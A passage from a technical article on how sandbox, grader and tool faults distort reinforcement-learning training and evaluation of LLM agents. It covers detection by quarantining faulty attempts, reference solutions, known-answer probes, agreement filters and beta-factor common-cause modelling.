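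Sakib also tested a grader that wrongly failed 10% of correct attempts. When these errors were independent, 55.8% of the groups of eight correct attempts still had mixed rewards. If the grader wrongly fails one of eight correct attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of about −2.5. Agents trained with these errors still completed 88.0% of tasks in the final test, compared with 89.9% for agents trained without faults. Occasional random errors may therefore do little harm, although the experiment covered only one small model and 100 training steps.

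Faults often come in clusters. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes the system that supplies sandboxes for training coding agents at Amazon. In one set of 39 training runs, only 69.5% of the recorded starts obtained a sandbox. Twelve of the runs had trouble with a shared service that must approve every new sandbox, and their repeated requests lowered the average further. In the other 27 runs, 99.7% of starts succeeded.

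Yan and colleagues also found a silent fault that could affect every attempt at a task. They graded the known correct repairs for 500 programming tasks, and 15 of the repairs passed under some conditions but failed under others. For 11 of the 15, the verdict changed when the sandbox had no outgoing network access. An agent that wrote the same repair in that sandbox would get a reward of 0 every time. The system now checks before training that the known repair passes and that an empty one fails. This check rejected two tasks because the empty repair passed.

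### KAT-Coder's sandbox repairs

Faults in the sandbox can look like a flaw in the learning method. In *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, the KwaiKAT Team (2026) reports that training of its earlier coding model, KAT-Coder-V2, often crashed and that rewards rose slowly. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and put considerable effort into adjusting it. The team then audited a sample of early attempts and found that roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

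The team describes two main causes in detail:

| Cause | Effect | Repair | Attempts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk pressure: many large container images filled the disks to about 95% | Constant clean-up slowed the sandboxes until attempts timed out | Delete images early if training is unlikely to need them again soon | From 6–7% to below 1% |
| Overridden environment variables: the set-up of remote sandboxes replaced some system settings | Test programs read the wrong settings and returned wrong verdicts | Correct the set-up code | From 6–7% to below 1% |

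The full disks caused timeouts, which visibly ended the attempts. The wrong variables silently turned passes into failures or the reverse. In the worst cases, a single error at the sandbox boundary left the agent with empty replies for about 40 steps.

The developer reports that after the repairs, errors in the sandbox's feedback fell from about 16% to below 2%, and training collapses became roughly a tenth as common. However, the team did not train the same model with and without the repairs, and other changes it made, such as more varied harnesses and a new reward system, may have contributed.

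KAT-Coder-V2.5's trainer compares each reward with an estimate from a second model, called a critic, instead of with a group mean as in GRPO. The advantages calculated above therefore don't apply to it directly, but a false reward still misleads the training because both the agent and the critic learn from it.

### Removing faulty attempts before scoring

Developers can keep host faults out of the comparison by excluding ("quarantining") the affected attempts from training. Pu and colleagues did this when they trained an agent on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps that the agent operates by writing code.

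The trainer has to leave out the faulty attempts before it calculates the mean and standard deviation. In the example with the broken host, this leaves two passes and two failures, which get advantages of +1 and −1, as they would have if both hosts had worked. If the trainer scored all eight attempts and only then dropped the four faulty ones, the other four would keep their advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, because the false zeros would already have lowered the mean.

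A smaller group is also less likely to contain both a pass and a failure. On a task that an agent passes 5% of the time, 34% of groups of eight contain both, compared with 19% of groups of four. Developers can avoid this loss by replacing the missing attempts. *Orchard* (2026) describes a method that accounts for sandbox failures and keeps generating attempts until it can form a full group. A new attempt in a clean sandbox is safer than repeating the interrupted step, which may already have taken effect (*Belayer*, 2026).

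Deciding which attempts to remove is hard because an agent that runs its own code can cause the same failures as a faulty host. Pu and colleagues give an attempt a reward of 0 if the agent wrote an endless loop or used up its own memory. They quarantine the attempt if the server process died or if another attempt on the same machine used up the memory. An attempt that runs out of memory ends without a verdict either way, and only the server's records can show which attempt was responsible.

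If the server classifies a crash caused by the agent as its own fault, the trainer drops the attempt, and the model never learns to avoid the code that caused the crash. If the server classifies a host fault as the agent's, the attempt is wrongly scored zero. Pu and colleagues call their rule for attributing crashes a heuristic and know of no exact method.

Other developers use the type of error to decide whether to penalise the agent. The training set-up in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) excludes temporary sandbox and network errors but gives a reward of 0 for timeouts and for running out of memory. This rule is easy to apply, but it would have penalised the KAT-Coder agents for timeouts caused by full disks.

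Training runs stalled at about 47% of AppWorld tasks before Pu and colleagues stabilised their server, and similar runs afterwards reached 73 to 74%. The new server also limited each worker's memory, restarted unhealthy workers and isolated attempts from one another, so the effect of quarantine alone is unknown. The researchers did not record how many attempts they quarantined.

### Silent faults between the environment and the trainer

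Quarantine requires some sign of a fault. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) studied faults that give no sign and occur where the environment and the trainer exchange data. They trained small controllers, rather than language-model agents, on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, running, hopping and pushing an object with a robot arm.

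The researchers altered the exchanged data in up to 23 ways. For example, they replaced an observation, an action or a reward with zero, the value from the previous step or a value from another copy of the environment. They also skipped steps and misreported the end of an episode (one run at the task). Each fault affected one value, a small share of the values or all of them. Two further faults falsified only the trainer's log.

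| Check | What it compares | What it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Rewards at the start and end of training | At most one run in ten, or 33 to 48% if every value was wrong |
| Normal range | Final reward with those of ten fault-free runs | At most 21%, unless every value was wrong |
| Identical weights | The trained controller with one from a fault-free run that used the same random numbers | Every fault in the exchanged data, except in 12 hopping runs where training never used the altered value; no log faults |
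| Episode record | The trainer's log with a record kept at the environment | Both log faults, and faults that noticeably changed rewards or the number or length of episodes; none in observations or actions |
| Step ledger | Records of every step kept on both sides | Every fault in the exchanged data, in all 585 runs on three tasks |

A fault can make a reward curve look perfect. When Gou and Lu set every reward to zero, the log for the pendulum showed a score of 0, the best possible, but the controllers' real scores were between −1,196 and −1,639.

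Most of the faults did little damage to the trained controllers. Of the 728 runs with altered data that passed both reward checks, 723 produced controllers that scored no more than three standard deviations below fault-free ones. The step ledger compares the two sides directly, so it was certain to detect any difference between them. In the experiment, it also identified the first altered value and added a median of only 3% to training time on the pendulum.

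The small effect on the controllers probably does not extend to language-model agents. The four tasks give a reward at every step, so one wrong value among thousands has little effect. An agent trained with GRPO often gets a single reward for a whole attempt, so one wrong value can turn a pass into a failure and shift the advantages of the whole group. Gou and Lu caution that their result may not hold where rewards are rare or tasks are long.

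The step ledger should carry over better, because comparing two records works for any kind of data. It could catch a fault that occurred in KAT-Coder's training. Harnesses often pass on a model's output as text instead of tokens. Converting this text back into tokens may split the words differently, and the trainer then adjusts the model for tokens the model never generated. The KwaiKAT Team found such mismatches in about 40% of samples from tasks with around 200 turns, and now passes on the original tokens.

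However, a ledger cannot detect a fault inside the environment. If the catalogue API ignores the tumour condition, the environment sends 230 and the trainer's side receives 230, so the records match. A ledger would also have missed KAT-Coder's overridden variables, because the test programs' verdict was wrong before it reached the trainer.

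## Finding a shared fault and separating the attempts

Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if a strong model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. How far a developer can rely on this rule depends on how common broken tasks and very hard tasks are.

### When repeated failure means a broken task

Suppose 5% of the tasks in a benchmark are broken, so that every attempt at them fails. On the other tasks, the agent's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a working task has success rate p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaged over all values of p, this is 1/(k + 1). By Bayes' rule, the chance that a task is broken after k failures and no success is

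0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/(k + 1))

This gives 24% after five failures and 84% after 100. An agent often fails five times in a row on a task it solves occasionally, but after 100 failures the only likely explanations are a broken task or a success rate close to zero.

If success rates are spread evenly, very few tasks are nearly impossible for the agent, but real benchmarks may contain more. The table shows the chance that a task is broken if some of the working tasks are impossible for this agent.

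| Failures without a success | No impossible tasks | 1% impossible | 5% impossible | 10% impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 23% | 20% | 17% |
| 20 | 52% | 48% | 35% | 26% |
| 100 | 84% | 72% | 46% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 82% | 50% | 33% |

If 5% of tasks are broken, the rule holds only if fewer than about 4% are impossible for the agent. That is plausible for a strong model on an ordinary benchmark, but not for a weak model or a benchmark of unsolved problems. The rule is also weaker when broken tasks are rare. If only 1% of tasks are broken and none are impossible, a task that has failed 100 times has about an even chance of being broken.

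The calculation also assumes that the 100 attempts fail independently when the task works. If they all run during one afternoon when an API the task needs is down, a working task gets zero successes. Other tasks that use the API would also fail during those hours, but a developer who looks only at the one task can't see that.

### Running a known solution

A developer can often tell a broken task from an impossible one by running a reference solution, which is work known to be correct. More attempts by the agents don't help, because both kinds of task produce only failures. Anthropic recommends preparing a reference solution for every task to prove that the task is solvable and that the graders are set up correctly. To find a sandbox fault, the developer should run the reference solution in the same sandbox as the agents, with the same image, memory limit and network rules.

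In the earlier example of the London shop's sales program, if the sandbox is set to Tokyo time, a correct repair produces the wrong monthly totals and fails the tests, so the fault is in the environment. If the memory limit is too low, a reference solution that reads the sales line by line still passes, although every agent that loads the whole file crashes. A reference solution tests only the parts of the execution layer that it uses, so if the developer copies a finished repair into the sandbox, the agents' search tool also remains untested.

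Running the reference solution also doesn't test the task description, because the person who wrote the solution knows where the tests look for the file, even if the description never mentions the location. Anthropic's standard for a good task is therefore that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, built these checks into an automated system for diagnosing agent failures. Before it blames an agent for a failure, the system requires three things of the task:

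1. The reference solution passes, and an agent that does nothing fails.
2. The checking program does not depend on anything inaccessible.
3. A separate agent, which can read the task but not change it, finds no shortcuts, missing requirements or leaked solutions.

The review by the separate agent caught invalid tasks that had passed the other checks.

The system then tests its explanation of the failure. For example, if an agent computed a total but never saved the report, the system builds new tasks that also end with saving a file but use different data or formats. Across three or more such tasks, Huang and colleagues attribute the error to the agent's behaviour if it recurs in at least two thirds, and to the original task if it recurs in none. Several attempts at one task count only once, so a fault in a single environment can't be mistaken for a habit of the agent.

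If all the new tasks use a faulty tool, the error would recur in all of them, and the system would still wrongly attribute it to the agent unless a reference solution used the same tool. Running a different model on the same tasks would help, because a shared fault is more likely if both models have the same problem.

### Asking a tool a question with a known answer

A developer can also test a tool directly with a known-answer probe, a call whose correct result they already know. For the catalogue API, someone could hand-count the tumour samples that passed quality control and store the result, 90. Before each batch of attempts, a program would query the API for that count and compare the reply with 90.

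The probe has to resemble the agents' calls. If it requested only the samples that passed quality control, the faulty API would correctly return 230 and the probe would pass. The probe should also use the same tool code, access key and kind of sandbox as the agents. A cache can also hide the fault by returning a correct reply stored before the API broke. If the data changes often, the developer can add a few artificial records that nobody else edits and query those.

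One suitable probe is enough to catch a fault that affects every call. If a fault affects only a fraction f of calls, the chance that at least one of n independent probes meets it is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of calls affected | 1 probe | 10 probes | 100 probes | Probes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 5 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
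| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

If a rare fault affects a fraction f of calls, it takes about 3/f probes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. 100 probes without an error are still compatible with a fault in up to about 3% of calls.

The formula overstates the protection if the probes are not independent. Twenty probes sent within one second all fall inside a thirty-second outage or all miss it, so they give little more protection than one probe. If the developer knows how the system is divided, probing every part works better than sampling at random. Suppose one of ten hosts has a broken copy of the tool. Ten probes, each sent from a randomly chosen host, find it 65% of the time, while one probe from each host is certain to find it.

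### Grouping failures by component

Past failures can also help identify the faulty component if the harness recorded which components each attempt used. The table shows invented results for 80 attempts at many tasks; 26 of the attempts failed.

| Grouped by | Failures |
|---|---|
| Host | A: 3 of 20; B: 4 of 20; C: 15 of 20; D: 4 of 20 |
| Start time | Morning: 14 of 40; afternoon: 12 of 40 |
| Tool version | Old: 12 of 40; new: 14 of 40 |
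| Data source | Main database: 19 of 60; copy: 7 of 20 |

Attempts failed 75% of the time on host C and 18% of the time on the other hosts. The other groupings show no clear difference. Host C may be faulty, or it may have received the hardest tasks. The developer can find out by rerunning some of host C's failed tasks on host A and some of host A's successful tasks on host C. Host C is the cause if the first group now succeeds and the second now fails, but not if both groups get the same results as before.

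Two changes may also coincide. If the developer installs a new tool version at noon, just as traffic increases, they cannot tell from the later failures which change caused them. And if a developer tries enough groupings, one will stand out by chance. With 20 unrelated groupings and a 5% chance of a false pattern in each, the chance of at least one false pattern is 64%, so a suspicious grouping needs a rerun before anyone replaces a server.

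Silent faults may not make attempts fail visibly, so the developer should group the answers. If every attempt with the old tool version returns 90 and every attempt with the new one returns 230, the versions are worth comparing. But when all attempts use the same version, grouping can't reveal the fault, so the developer needs results from an earlier day or has to run a few attempts with another version.

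Even a simple text search across many records can find faults that people miss when they read records one at a time. Wang and colleagues used one to find the 26 Magentic-One runs that a content filter had ended. The existing labels named a responsible agent or a type of mistake, and none fitted a crash at the model provider.

The records also often contain clues to agents' own mistakes. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined closely, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A separate reader of the records would therefore have had evidence of the error, although most of these errors came from the agents' decisions rather than broken tools. A language model made these judgements from a single reading of each run, so the percentages are less certain than the count from the text search.

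Grouping by outcome alone can combine different faults. A missing report may mean that the agent never tried to save it or that the disk write failed, and only the disk problem is likely to affect other agents on the same host. Huang and colleagues therefore group failures by the explanation of what went wrong. Human reviewers accepted 90.0% of the descriptions the system assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones.

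### Answering only when attempts agree

Developers who cannot check an answer sometimes use agreement between attempts as a safeguard. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested two ways of doing this. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, using tools that searched and retrieved from a fixed set of texts. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several documents. Mehta then used these runs to simulate groups of three.

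| Model | One attempt | Majority of three | Only when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting gained 0 to 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three attempts agreed gained 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but about one point for Gemini. This rule left 35 to 46% of the questions unanswered.

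Voting helped so little because the agents often repeated their mistakes. According to Mehta, an early wrong step commits the agent to a path that ends in the same wrong answer. On 5.5 to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, agents took at most two different paths across ten runs and reached a wrong majority answer. No filter based on agreement can remove such errors. Some of them were scoring mistakes, though, as roughly 30% of the consistent "wrong" answers among the hardest questions were right but spelled differently from the answer key.

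Disagreement between runs was still a better sign of error than the agents' stated confidence. For the three models in this comparison, Mehta also asked the agent after each run how confident it was. Given one wrong and one right answer, consistency between runs identified the wrong one 65 to 74% of the time, compared with 48 to 55% for stated confidence and 50% for guessing.

All the tools in the experiment worked. The earlier calculation of what agreement proves suggests that the filter would select for a shared silent fault. Suppose that when its tools work, a model is right on 80% of questions, and the filter keeps 60% of the questions, with 88% accuracy. Now suppose that on 5% of all questions, a silent fault gives every attempt the same wrong value. The filter keeps all of these because the attempts agree, so the fault accounts for 8% of the answers it keeps. Accuracy drops from 88%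 to 81% with the filter and from 80% to 76% without it, so the filter's advantage shrinks from eight points to five.

Running more attempts does not solve this. Mehta proves that, with enough independent runs, the observed agreement approaches the true probability of the agent's most common answer. If the search tool always returns the same wrong document, the agent may give the same wrong answer almost every time, and the agreement score will accurately measure how often it does so. Mehta notes that the proof would fail if runs affected one another, for example by changing a shared database. A read-only tool with a persistent bug meets the proof's conditions, yet it can still cause wrong answers to pass the filter.

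### What separation can and cannot remove

Agreement between attempts is evidence about the tools only if the attempts use different ones. A developer can separate attempts in several ways, but each leaves other faults in place.

| What differs between attempts | Faults that no longer reach every attempt | Faults that still do |
|---|---|---|
| Host | A full disk, an overloaded machine | A defect in the container image |
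| Time | A short outage, an exhausted hourly quota | A persistent bug |
| Tool code | A bug that drops part of a request or reply | A wrong reply from the API behind both tools |
| Data source | A wrong or outdated record in one source | An error that both sources copied from a third |

In the catalogue example, only a different data source would help, such as a direct count in the database.

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much protection a second component gives when the separation is incomplete. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it in a handbook for its risk analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). The model splits a component's total failure probability Q into an individual part and a common part:

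Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The factor β is the share of failures that come from a common cause, and the model assumes that such a cause disables every component in the group. If two data sources are each faulty 5% of the time and fail independently, both are faulty 0.05² = 0.25% of the time. If a fifth of their faults come from a common upstream source (β = 0.2), a shared fault occurs 1% of the time, each source has its own fault 4% of the time, and both are faulty about 0.01 + 0.04² = 1.16% of the time.

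| Share of faults that are common (β) | Both of two sources faulty | All of three sources faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 0.2 | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 0.5 | 2.56% | 2.50% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

When the two sources share some faults, making them more independent helps more than adding a third. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the probability from 1.16% to 0.70%, while adding a third source with the same upstream reduces it only to 1.01%.

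According to the NRC handbook, most plant operators have replaced the beta-factor model with more detailed ones, but it remains useful where data are scarce. Its main simplification is to assume that a common cause affects every component or none. The NRC's own models instead estimate how often a failure involves exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. This approach would suit agents better, since some shared faults affect only some of the attempts, such as three out of five, but it requires records of many past failures. The value of 0.2 used here is only an illustration.

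A preliminary review of NRC records on 341 common-cause failures at nuclear plants from 1989 to 2021 found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. The NRC concludes that components in different units are less strongly linked than those in the same system of one unit. This supports separation in general, although the database was not designed to record failures across units.

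The handbook also lists similar hardware, design, maintenance, operation and environment as links between components. The counterparts for agents include identical container images, a common software library, simultaneous updates, the same documentation and one network. Using a different supplier does not by itself remove any of these links, and the NRC warns that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. In 1998, the packing, a seal around the shaft, failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. Both types of pump had similar seals. Likewise, two companies' search tools may rely on the same web index.

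### Comparing sources instead of counting attempts

Separate sources help most directly when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. If all attempts use one source that is faulty 5% of the time, pass@k cannot exceed 95%. Splitting the attempts between two such sources with β = 0.2 raises this limit to 98.84%, because only one source has to work.

Voting doesn't benefit in the same way. If three attempts use source A and two use source B, a fault in A still decides the vote. A developer should therefore compare the sources with each other and give each one vote, however many attempts used it. Assume that individual faults produce different wrong values and common faults produce the same one, and leave out the agents' own mistakes. The results are then as follows:

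| Method, with β = 0.2 | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Two sources, answer only if they agree | 91.2% | 1% | 7.8% |
| Three sources, answer if at least two agree | 98.5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Using two sources reduces wrong answers from 5% to 1%, but leaves more than 5% of questions unanswered because the sources disagree. A third source settles most of these disagreements but doesn't correct errors that come from a common upstream source. In practice, two sources may also disagree when neither is faulty, for instance because one counts samples and the other counts patients. Someone then has to reconcile the definitions before the comparison is useful.

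Giving agents different tools allows a comparison only if at least two of the tools can answer the same question. *BusMA* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several specialised agents exchange messages and a chair with no tools combines their findings. In one test, the system had to choose which of four molecules has C3h symmetry. Only the web agent could search the internet. It wrongly reported that triisopropyl borate does, and it described the other candidates only as possible. The chair could not check the claim, so it chose the answer the web agent had stated most confidently.

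Peng and colleagues attribute the mistake to retrieval, though the web agent may have misread a correct search result. They conclude that errors can spread undetected when only one agent has a given tool. Their system of specialised agents was still more accurate than a single agent with the same model and tools, by an average of 5.8 percentage points across 12 sets of tasks. The largest gains came where other agents could check intermediate steps, as in arithmetic puzzles. A second agent with a different search service could have checked the symmetry claim, but one with the same service might have found the same misleading page.

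### Separate sources or better checks

A second source costs money and needs maintenance, and it may be worse than the one it is meant to check. The alternative is to keep one tool and test it more thoroughly. Under the assumptions above, comparing two sources catches every fault except the common ones, so it catches a share 1 − β of all faults. With β = 0.2, a second source therefore prevents as many wrong answers as a check that catches 80% of the single tool's faults. A check that catches 90% would leave 0.5% of answers wrong instead of 1%.

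Developers rarely know how many faults a check will catch. The invariant check by Dip and colleagues prevented about 98% of wrong answers from the faults they had designed it for, but only about 60% from faults they wrote later. The check beats a second source with β = 0.2 if it prevents 98% of wrong answers, but not if it prevents 60%. A second source can help even when nobody anticipated the fault. But β is just as hard to know, and developers may underestimate it because suppliers seldom disclose where their data come from.

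The number of extra calls also depends on where the developer applies each method. Suppose 100 tasks receive five attempts each, and every attempt makes 20 tool calls, for a total of 10,000. Sending every call to a second source as well would double that number. Twenty known-answer probes before the batch would add 0.2%, and checking each task's final answer with one query to a second source would add 1%. The probes catch persistent faults before the agents waste work, but they cover only the questions the developer thought of. The final queries test the actual answers, but they may come too late if an agent has already sent a payment based on a wrong value.

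For most batches, it therefore makes sense to let all attempts use the best available tool, test it beforehand and keep the second source for the final answers. Running whole attempts on separate tools is worthwhile mainly when a fault would spoil long stretches of work, or when a program can recognise the one attempt that succeeded. If only one source exists, as with many private databases, the developer has to rely on known answers and invariants, and check any changes an agent makes by reading the stored result through another route.
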